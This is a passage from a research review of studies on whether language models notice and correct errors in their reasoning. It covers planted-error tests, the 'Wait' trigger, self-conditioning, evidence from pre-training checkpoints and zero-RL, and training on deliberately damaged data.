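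The more serious gap is that Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, so the word could not make a correct solution wrong. Huang and colleagues had objected for the same reason to using answer keys to decide when a model should revise. Outside the experiment, someone or something would have to decide when to add "Wait", and a model that could do so reliably would not need the word added.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, four instruction-tuned models stated their confidence after each step of a solution. Changing the stated confidence at a wrong step from 95% to 10% raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points, but inserting the same low confidence after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

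Suppose that adding doubt raises accuracy by g points after a wrong step and lowers it by l points after a right one. Adding doubt then helps overall only if more than l/(g + l) of the steps it follows are wrong. With the largest effects in the study, which may not come from the same model, this threshold is just over half. "Wait" may do less damage than an explicit statement of 10% confidence, but Tsui's data cannot show whether it does.

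### Why the recovery rates differ

Silver and colleagues emphasize that models correct planted errors, while Tsui emphasizes that they fail to, but their results are similar for the two non-reasoning models that both tested. Llama 3.3 70B recovered from errors in its own GSM8K solutions 43.1% of the time in Silver and colleagues' study and 27.5% in Tsui's. Qwen 2.5 72B did better in Tsui's study, despite its more pessimistic conclusion, recovering 58.0% of the time compared with 41.8% in Silver and colleagues'.

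The choice of models explains much of the difference in averages. Two of Silver's seven models were reasoning models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, recovered almost completely. Tsui's main average excluded reasoning models, and those that Tsui tested separately had small or even negative blind spots. Small models did poorly in both studies.

The studies also compare recovery with different baselines. Silver and colleagues used the model's error-free score and treated any recovery well above zero as evidence of an ability to self-correct. Tsui used the model's correction of a user's error, so a model that corrects 40% of its own errors and 90% of the user's has a blind spot of 56%, though it could also count as able to self-correct by Silver and colleagues' standard.

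The two experiments also left the models different amounts of work. In Silver's experiment, most of the solution was still unwritten, so a model could recover without mentioning the error by using the right number from the question in its next step. In Tsui's GSM8K problems, the faulty reasoning was already complete, so the model had to go back and correct it. Both studies scored the final answer, and Silver's also credited very late corrections. In one problem, Qwen 2.5 72B finished with a total of $156, then corrected the wrong hourly wage in its text and recalculated the answer as $130.

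Jia and Mu found far higher recovery than either study. Gemma 2 9B recovered 96.1% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 12.1% for the larger Gemma 2 27B in Silver's experiment. Jia and Mu kept only problems that the model had first solved correctly, but this can explain little of the gap, because Gemma 2 27B solves 90.8% without a planted error. A likelier cause is how they planted errors. They changed a single number or operator, so the step may still show its correct result. Silver's instructions to Llama 3.1 405B included an example that also recalculated the result to make the wrong step look consistent.

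Jia and Mu conclude that the type of error hardly matters. In their statistical model, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation in whether an error led to a wrong answer, and error type for 0.8%. Errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on the difficult reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Two human annotators checked 500 continuations and agreed in every case on whether the error had carried through.

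The evidence for an effect of difficulty is convincing, but error type also clearly mattered in at least one case. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, while verbal errors, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, did so at most about a quarter of the time. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single recovery rate without a description of the errors.

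### Planted errors and a model's own errors

A model usually makes an error because it assigned the wrong token a high probability. It may assign a planted error a low probability from the start, which could make the error easier to detect. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the poor transfer that Wu and colleagues found in training is consistent with it.

Tsui's benchmark also tested three small models on their own wrong solutions, placed in the user's message, where models usually correct planted errors well. The models corrected only 6% to 10% of these errors. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 9.9% of its own errors presented this way, but 65.2% of the planted GSM8K errors. The problems that a model gets wrong are harder than average, and excluding the olympiad-level problems raised the rates slightly, to between 10% and 13%. Models probably fail to correct natural errors like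 these mainly because they lack the knowledge to correct them, regardless of who appears to have written the errors.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* measured models' stated confidence when they made errors of their own. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions to problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. At that step, the models' average confidence that the solution was still on track ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. It distinguished wrong steps from sound ones at the same position barely better than chance, with scores of 0.500 to 0.561 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

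The study counted 231 of these 2,017 solutions (11%) as reaching the right answer despite the error, with rates from 7% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. The true rate is probably somewhat lower. In a test on 100 error-free solutions, Claude wrongly reported an error in three, and false alarms at that rate could account for about 60 of the 231. The rest would be real recoveries from on-policy errors, made by models that were not prompted to review them and had not reported much doubt.

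So planted errors don't always overstate a model's ability to correct itself. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 17% of its own errors here, but from only 1.9% of the errors planted in its output in Tsui's GSM8K test. The two tests used different problems and sampling settings, and models in Tsui's test had to overturn a complete line of reasoning.

Models trained to reason have more chances to recover from an error, since they often try several approaches before answering. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models recover from a wrong first step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and Qwen3 8B each attempted problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, 64 times per problem. The researchers treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model draw a conclusion from that step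 alone. When that conclusion was wrong, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the final answer was on average 40% lower. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern.

Hard problems produce both bad starts and wrong final answers, so this correlation does not prove that the start caused the failure. Liao and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty and still found drops of 33% to 43%, although each group covered a wide range of difficulty.

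They also planted errors directly. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model received this text as its first step, followed by "Alternatively". The DeepSeek model then solved 28.5% of the problems, compared with 94.8% with the unaltered text. Qwen3 8B solved 37.0% with the altered text and 71.4% with the unaltered text.

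These drops exaggerate the harm, because the unaltered text practically gave the model the solution. A fairer baseline would be the model's accuracy without that text. On a separate benchmark of faulty first steps, the researchers found that eight reasoning models lost at most 11.4%. Still, the results with planted errors show that reasoning models can miss a small error on hard problems, even with a word that invites another approach. Their blind spots were small in Tsui's tests but may not stay small on problems this hard.

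Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, studied solutions that had failed without any planted error. They cut Qwen3 4B's failed attempts at AIME problems at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the cases they show, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later cut and stayed low after that, so it seems to reach a point after which it rarely recovers.

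Some of that drop may have occurred because each continuation had to fit within the original token limit, so a later cut left fewer tokens for a new approach. Also, not every failed attempt contains a clear mistake to correct. In the example that Jeon and colleagues print, the model was stuck checking its work over and over.

Adding "Wait" at the cut hardly changed the success rate, which seems to contradict Tsui. An unrelated word such as "turtle" did about as well. The same text worked much better as a new message from the user. One likely reason is that Jeon and colleagues tested a model that already reasons at length and often writes words like "Wait" itself, so adding another has little effect. Tsui's largest gains came from models that would otherwise have stopped or continued without a pause.

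The token limit also makes the benefit of a user message harder to interpret. The message in the main experiments was "Resolve this concisely", which can help a model finish within the limit even if it finds no error. Doubling the limit cut the full method's lead over the best competing method from 16.2 points to 4.9.

### When errors lead to more errors

An uncorrected error can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly.

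Accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. To find out whether length or earlier mistakes were responsible, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. They then measured whether the model did the next addition correctly from the previous total, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new error.

Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 even when the history contained no errors, so length accounted for some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Increasing model size largely solved the length problem but not self-conditioning. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history but less accurate after a faulty one.

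The measure would count self-correction as an error, because a model that restored the right total after a wrong one would give an answer that differs from the expected addition. Such corrections are unlikely to explain the drop, since the models answered without written reasoning and would have had to sum as many as a hundred numbers at once to restore the total.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern in its context, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Prompting the models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

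Qwen 3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they seem to have avoided the errors' influence by ignoring them rather than correcting them. Reinforcement learning may also have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

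These results count against a universal tendency to recover, because the same kind of network that sometimes repairs an error can also imitate it. They don't establish a universal tendency to fail, either. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as a property of current models that is not inherent to Transformers and that further training might change.

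## Evidence from models at successive stages of training

Silver et al. and Tsui planted errors in the output of models that had all gone through post-training, so the recoveries they saw could have come from that training. If a checkpoint saved midway through pre-training already recovers from errors, post-training cannot be the only source of the ability. The ability could still come from the training text rather than the Transformer's design, because such a checkpoint has already learned from a great deal of text. A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, since an early checkpoint may be unable to do the arithmetic or follow the prompt.

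### Recovery from errors during pre-training

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The checkpoints came from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. All were saved before mid-training, after between 38 billion and 6 trillion tokens of training.

The six tasks were GSM8K, a cleaned-up version called GSM8K-Platinum, BIG-Bench Hard, TriviaQA, and two CruxEval tasks, in which the model predicts either the output or the input of a short Python program. The model received a question, misleading material that ended in a wrong answer, and the word "Wait,", and had to continue from there.

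One version of the test used misleading material from an outside source. For GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 turned a correct solution into a small program, changed the program in one of seven ways, such as altering an operation or dropping a step, and turned it back into prose. In the other version, the model continued from its own failed attempt. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered incorrectly. This left between 41 and 988 questions, depending on the task and the model size.

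Even an early checkpoint could produce a convincing correction. In one problem, Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The planted solution had the right amounts for the radiator ($80) and the labor ($150), but gave $80 as the total. The 7B model, less than a tenth of the way through pre-training, wrote that it had forgotten to include the mechanic and answered $230.

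The table shows how many of the 40 checkpoints recovered at least once and how closely accuracy correlated with the logarithm of pre-training compute. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight line. The last column shows how closely the same logarithm correlated with how often a model openly acknowledged an error in its own attempt, whether or not it then got the answer right.

| Task | Checkpoints that recovered, planted errors | Checkpoints that recovered, own errors | Correlation for accuracy, planted errors | Correlation for accuracy, own errors | Correlation for acknowledging own errors |
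|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, predict input | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predict output | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Models recovered at least once from planted errors in 231 of the 240 combinations of task and checkpoint, and from their own errors in 154. The correlation between accuracy and computation averaged 0.76 for planted errors but 0.36 for the model's own. Later checkpoints acknowledged their own errors more often, but repairs increased much less consistently.

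### How much a recovery proves

Requiring only one success sets a low threshold, since a checkpoint that solved just one of the 9,070 items in the planted GSM8K set would count as able to recover. The paper describes the result for the models' own errors as self-correction in "about 64.2% of task attempts", but 64.2% is 154 out of 240 combinations, each of which covers dozens or hundreds of attempts. The correlations don't show how large the improvement was. A steady rise in accuracy from 1% to 3% could give the same correlation as a rise from 10% to 60%.

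The measure also counts every correct answer as reflection. If the model did not acknowledge an error, Shah and colleagues classed its correct answer as "implicit reflection", so a lucky guess can count. In BIG-Bench Hard, 23 of the 27 kinds of problem are multiple choice, and seven of those offer only two answers. In those seven, a model that first chose wrongly only has to switch. On TriviaQA, the misleading material is a passage about a similar subject, and the model can succeed by ignoring it and remembering the fact. Some of the altered GSM8K solutions contain the right answer, because the planted error is an unnecessary calculation added after it.

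An acknowledged error can also lead to a right answer by luck. In one of the paper's examples, a model had calculated that a mixture contained 14.67 liters of water. It then wrote "Wait," followed by a remark that this was not a whole number, and suggested rounding up to 15. The correct answer is 15, but the reason is that the spilled liter of orange drink was only two-thirds water, which the model had overlooked.

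The accuracy figures also mix recovery with general progress. A checkpoint that has learned more arithmetic will solve more problems after a misleading solution, even if it is no more likely to detect an error. Separating the two would require comparing each checkpoint's scores on the same questions with and without the misleading text.

On GSM8K problems with planted errors, the share that models solved while acknowledging an error rose with computation (a correlation of 0.86), but the share they solved without acknowledging one did not (0.01). DeepSeek-V3 judged which responses contained an acknowledgment. When checked against human labels on three of the tasks, 95% to 100% of the responses it flagged were correctly identified, but it missed 24% to 39% of the real acknowledgments. The rise in acknowledged corrections is therefore unlikely to consist mostly of guesses or mislabelled responses.

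The "Wait," trigger contributed a large part of the effect. On GSM8K-Platinum, Shah and colleagues also tried no trigger at all and the stronger "Wait, I made a mistake". Later checkpoints recovered more often even without a trigger, usually without mentioning the error. With "Wait,", accuracy closely followed the formula

accuracy = e × (accuracy after "I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (silent recovery without a trigger),

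where e is the share of responses that acknowledged an error. When "Wait," led a model to acknowledge an error, in other words, the model did about as well as if the text had told it that there was one. Shah and colleagues interpret this as proof of a causal link. It is suggestive, but a model may acknowledge errors mainly on the problems it could solve anyway.

Shah and colleagues compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong final answer after misleading reasoning. Without a trigger, the wrong answer was consistently more likely, but the gap shrank during pre-training and nearly closed at some 32B checkpoints.

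The experiment establishes that models can sometimes correct planted errors before any post-training, at least with a trigger such as "Wait,". The tests don't measure how well models distinguish wrong solutions from right ones, because every solution was wrong. A checkpoint that objected to any solution followed by "Wait," would have seemed good at reflection.

### Base models and the "aha moment"

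Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model, a method called zero-RL, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts, DeepSeek reported that responses grew longer and more accurate during training, and that the model had an "aha moment" when it began to reconsider its own output. Zeng, Huang and colleagues soon reported the same thing in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, after a few training steps. If reinforcement learning creates the ability to reconsider, base models should not have it.

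*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), a pilot study by Zichen Liu and others at Sea AI Lab, examined replications of DeepSeek's experiment and found signs of self-reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning began. In a fuller paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek's own V3 base model on 500 questions from MATH.

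V3 also reflected before reinforcement learning. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave the correct formula for the number of entries. Another of the paper's examples is weaker evidence because the model had no error to correct. It wrote "Aha!" when it noticed a useful identity.

To count reflections, the researchers searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" and had GPT-4o mini judge the responses. They accepted only cases where both methods agreed, because either method alone made mistakes. In one response, "check again" was part of an instruction to try the next number. The researchers left "wait" off the list because it too often appeared without real reflection. The preferred phrases varied by model family, with Qwen2.5 models often writing "double-check" and Llama models favoring "think again".

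These results show that the base model already reflected before reinforcement learning, although R1-Zero did so more often. They don't establish that ordinary text was enough to teach the behavior, because DeepSeek has not released V3's training data and the prompt in this test described an assistant that thinks through its reasoning before answering.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small base model, spontaneously reflected in about 0.6% of its responses to MATH-500. In the example they print, the model wrote "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences" but still gave the wrong answer, 2 instead of 504.

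Zhu and colleagues then gave the base model the opening of a solution by a related model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, cut off just before that model wrote "wait". The base model now reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the trained model did so almost every time. Both figures include reflections that didn't fix a mistake. They conclude that the base model has a hidden capacity for reflection. But a base model continues text in the style it is given, and this text came from a model that often writes "wait", so the base model may have been imitating that style. To separate the two explanations, one would need the base model's rate of reflection at points where the trained model carried on without reconsidering.

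Reflection does not always help models after reinforcement learning, either. Zichen Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, since a model might reflect mostly when a solution is already going badly. Qwen Pilot (2026), an Alibaba research blog, describes more direct harm during zero-RL on Qwen2.5 32B. The model often reached a correct result and then changed it after needless reflection, which the blog calls an "Oops Moment".

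Longer responses are not reliable evidence of new self-correction, because the training algorithm alone can lengthen them. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, compares each response's reward with the average for the same question and divides the difference by the response's length. Each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token wrong answer, which encourages long wrong answers. When Zichen Liu and colleagues removed this division and a separate adjustment for question difficulty, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer during training.

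### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues studied the narrower question of when a model starts to write "wait". They counted the word in solutions to MATH-500 problems across 120 models and treated it as absent if a model used it fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. The table compares Olmo 3's jump in "wait" use after mid-training with the effects of other kinds of training.

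| Starting model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, end of pre-training | Mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Zero-RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Zero-RL (Kou and colleagues) | 16.9 → 76.0 | below 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Zero-RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 21.4 → 75.8 | 0 → below 0.01 |
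| Qwen3 4B | Zero-RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2 → 79.0 | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 35.8 → 89.5 | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Olmo 3 7B, finished base model | Zero-RL (Olmo team) | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo 7B | Zero-RL (Xiaomi) | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The word "wait" stayed absent in 17 of 18 zero-RL runs from base models that lacked it, while accuracy in those 17 rose by a median of 42.9 points. (The paper gives this figure for all 18, but the median for all 18 is about 41 based on its published scores.) The exception, Qwen3 4B, began to write sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning adopted the word.

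The table includes two Qwen2.5 32B models, one trained by zero-RL and the other by fine-tuning on R1's outputs. They reached similar accuracy, but only the fine-tuned model wrote "wait". A model can therefore become good at these problems without writing it.

The zero-RL models learned less reasoning than their accuracy gains suggest. In the test by Kou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0%. But Zichen Liu and colleagues got 69.0% on MATH-500 from the same base model when they gave it only the question, and zero when they used DeepSeek's prompt template. Much of the rise could therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format.

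When a base model already used "wait", reinforcement learning could make the word more or less frequent, depending on the training recipe. The Olmo team's run raised the rate to 1.58 times the base model's after 400 steps. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own recipe, which had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the rate fell to 0.81 times the base model's.

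They also introduced the word deliberately by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model used the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit, so reinforcement learning might have removed the word by favoring shorter answers. But the word also disappeared almost completely in a rerun with a higher limit, even among responses that finished.

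None of this shows when models gained the ability to self-correct. A model can reconsider a step using "however", which made up more than 99% of the sentence-opening words that signal reconsideration in the final models of three of these runs. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1's training by Xie and colleagues in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without exclamations like "Wait, wait". The word can also appear without any reconsideration. Human annotators judged only 2 of 27 uses from Olmo 3's pre-training checkpoints to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training.

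The two accounts of base models are compatible. Zichen Liu and colleagues found reflection in Qwen2.5 models by looking for phrases other than "wait", while Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the same family. Olmo 3's pre-training checkpoints also solved almost none of the MATH-500 problems, so the absence of "wait" in their answers is weak evidence about whether they could correct mistakes on easier problems.

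### Separating sensitivity from readiness

Counting "wait" cannot show whether the word responds to errors. The sensitivity score d′ can, because it compares a model's continuations of flawed and sound copies of the same partial solution. Kou and colleagues also calculated a second score, which measures how readily the model writes a revision marker at all:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

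A lower c means the model signals an error more readily. Suppose one model writes "wait" after 50% of flawed copies and 20% of sound ones, and another does so after 80% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 0.84, so they distinguish errors equally well. The second writes "wait" more often after both kinds of copy, so its c is −0.42 instead of +0.42. Someone who looked only at the flawed copies would wrongly conclude that the second model was better at noticing errors.

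Zero-RL on Olmo 3 7B changed both scores. These are the results for "wait" alone:

| Olmo 3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The base model's markers already carried information about errors, and reinforcement learning made them more informative and more frequent. Kou and colleagues had predicted instead that the word would lose its connection to errors as it became more common. The scores changed much less in the Olmo models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

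Even the better score leaves many false alarms. If one step in twenty were wrong, only about 13% of the final model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model. An occasional needless check does little harm if the model then confirms the step, but the test does not measure what the model does next, so it does not show whether the model repairs errors. It also covers only planted arithmetic errors.

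Kou and colleagues report the test only from the finished base model onward, which is the larger gap in the evidence on innateness. By then, Olmo 3 had trained on written-out reasoning during mid-training. Running the same test on earlier checkpoints, with problems easy enough for them to solve, would show whether sensitivity to errors appeared before that training.

Another experiment hints that a model can respond to "wait" without ever writing it. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step, and a language model labelled the continuations. By its labels, Qwen2.5 32B, which never wrote "wait" itself, revised the step 36 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next," but its labels matched human annotators' labels poorly on this task, and Kou and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive.

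Their check of automated labels matters for other studies of reflection because it shows that a labeller can distort a trend if its mistakes differ between checkpoints, even when it agrees fairly well with people overall. On 60 sentences from before and during Olmo 3's zero-RL training, human labels implied that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels implied a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second language model's labels also implied a rise.

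### Reasoning traces in pre-training data

Other base models besides Olmo 3 have learned from written-out reasoning, so it is difficult to say that any recent base model corrects itself "without special training". Kou and colleagues report that the base versions of Xiaomi's MiMo 7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B learned from data that included reasoning, and that these models write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per thousand tokens, respectively. All four Qwen3.5 base models they tested also use the word, between 0.93 and 1.96 times per thousand tokens.

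A base model that rarely writes "wait" may still have been trained on reasoning traces. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a pre-training stage with more reasoning and synthetic text but does not make clear whether it included full reasoning traces. The Qwen3 base models almost never wrote "wait", yet Qwen3 4B was the one that began to use it during zero-RL. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in that model. Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training included question-and-answer data, which Zichen Liu and colleagues suggest is why it answers questions so well without a template. A study that finds self-correction in a Qwen base model may therefore be measuring the effects of pre-training data that resembles post-training data.

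The presence of reasoning traces in training data also does not prove that they taught the model to repair errors. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which fine-tuning on more examples of successful correction did not raise the repair rate. Olmo 3's mid-training changed much more than the model's use of "wait", since accuracy on MATH-500 rose from almost nothing to 35.7% over the same stage.

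The OLMo 2 checkpoints are better evidence because they predate mid-training, and Shah and colleagues describe the checkpoints' training data as organic web text. The finished 7B base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens. The recoveries at these checkpoints suggest that a model can learn some error correction from ordinary text, which would make that ability "innate" in the weaker sense.

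## Controlled training experiments

The OLMo 2 checkpoints learned from web text, in which people often correct themselves, so their recoveries can't show what a Transformer would do without such examples. To find out, several groups have trained models on text they generated or deliberately damaged. The experimenter then knows which errors and corrections the model saw, and can change either the data or the network while keeping the other the same, though almost all of these experiments change only the data.

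### Grammars with damaged text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small Transformers from scratch on strings from artificial grammars. Each string starts as one symbol, and the grammar's fixed rules repeatedly replace every symbol with two or three others until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. For instance, one rule replaces 7 with 2 2 1. The strings are hundreds of digits long, and checking one by hand might take a person half an hour.

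To test recovery, the researchers took the first 50 digits of a valid string and gave each digit a 15% chance of being replaced with a random one. The model then wrote the rest. A completion counted as correct if it formed a valid string when joined to the original opening, so the model had to continue as if the errors had not happened. This is implicit recovery, since the model had no way to point out an error.

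Models trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the openings would have escaped damage by chance, so these models could sometimes recover from errors without having seen any in training. The 30% figure may overstate this ability, because an error in a part of the string that is already complete may not affect what should come next.

Adding errors to the training strings raised the success rate to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error, even when only a tenth of the strings contained errors. The training text still contained no corrections, but it included examples of strings continuing properly after an error, because the errors left the larger structure intact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

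These success rates hold only at low temperatures. At temperature 1, models trained on partly damaged data usually completed a valid opening correctly, but after a damaged opening their completions always contained further mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". A model that predicts its training data accurately has to behave this way, because an error in the opening suggests that the string is damaged and that more errors will follow. Any particular error is still less likely than the right digit, so a low temperature suppresses it. The same model can therefore recover from an error or add more, depending on the sampling temperature. The effect resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in large models, except that here the cause in the training data is known.

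### Mathematics with the mistakes left in

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on explicit corrections. They used program-generated word problems in which some quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a school, depend on others. Each sentence of a solution names one quantity and computes it. The arithmetic is easy, so the main error is starting on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

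Researchers first trained a model on error-free solutions, then trained a small add-on to predict from the model's internal state whether the quantity the model had just named could be computed yet. The add-on was right 99% of the time overall, but it detected only about 60% of the model's own first mistakes. The internal state therefore often contains evidence of a mistake even if the model never saw one in training, but this evidence is less reliable in the cases where a correction is needed. The model also could not act on this information, because its training text had no examples of abandoning a sentence.

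In one experiment, whenever the add-on detected a mistake in a sentence, a separate program deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest problems of one set, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector helped much more, since even a 1% detector error rate adds up over a long solution.

In the main experiment, the pre-training data included the mistakes. Before a correct sentence, the program sometimes inserted the start of a wrong one, followed by a special token that means "go back". All the pre-training runs used the same number of tokens, so models that saw more mistakes also saw fewer problems. The table shows accuracy on problems that needed more steps than any in training.

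| Training | Problems with 23 operations | Problems with 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free solutions | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| Mistakes inserted at a rate of 5% | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| Mistakes inserted at a rate of 20% | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Mistakes inserted at a rate of 50% | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| Error-free, then smallest partial fine-tuning on 20% data | 63.3 | 71.9 |
| Error-free, then largest partial fine-tuning on 20% data | 78.8 | 85.3 |
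| Error-free, then full fine-tuning on 20% data | 88.3 | 95.6 |

Partial fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, did not teach the model to correct errors. With the fewest added weights, it made the model worse. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it took as much additional training as the original pre-training, and the resulting model was no more accurate than one pre-trained on mistakes from the start with the same total number of tokens. Ye and colleagues conclude that models pre-trained on error-free text can learn to detect errors with almost no additional training, while learning to correct them requires major changes to the weights. They recommend adding corrections during pre-training.

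Accuracy after this training is not a direct measure of self-correction. The model trained with a 20% rate of mistakes went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. That could be enough to explain a gain of 14 points if most of those retries saved a solution. But the models may also have learned to make fewer mistakes in the first place. When the researchers inserted fake mistakes, which were just quantities from later in the solution and might already have been computable, accuracy on the 23-operation problems reached 91.0%, almost the same as with real ones. Such data teaches a model little about recognizing errors, though it does discourage jumping ahead. (At a rate of 50%, fake mistakes lowered accuracy to 61.1%.)

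The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in larger models. Reflection while answering rarely changes the final answer, but training on reflective examples makes the first attempt more accurate.

### A language with no way to say "I was wrong"

Proteins offer an unusually clean test because their sequences consist of 20 amino acids and cannot express a correction. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to work out the amino acids in a short protein fragment, or peptide, from the measured masses of its pieces. They added a "reflect" token to the vocabulary. In the altered training sequences, a randomly chosen or misplaced amino acid was followed by the reflect token and then the right amino acid. The training did not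 reward the model for producing the error.

When 90% of the training sequences contained such an error, the share of mouse peptides that the model predicted entirely correctly rose from 44.3% to 53.3%, and the share of human ones from 43.3% to 56.3%. A model that was trained with the reflect token only during fine-tuning never used it, and its whole-peptide accuracy hardly changed for most species.

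Explicit correction can explain very little of this gain. The best model used the reflect token in 4.5% of sequences, and only 12.7% of those reflections fixed an error. If each of these sequences contained one reflection, the model corrected itself in about 0.6% of all sequences, while the gains were 9 and 13 points. The researchers also credit reduced overfitting, because the constantly changing errors kept the model from memorizing its training sequences. Their measurements of error on new data support this explanation. When they placed the reflect token by hand after ten errors the model had missed, it corrected two.

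### Fine-tuning on injected errors

Wu and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning could teach self-correction to models that had gone through ordinary pre-training and post-training. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions, and another on data in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step.

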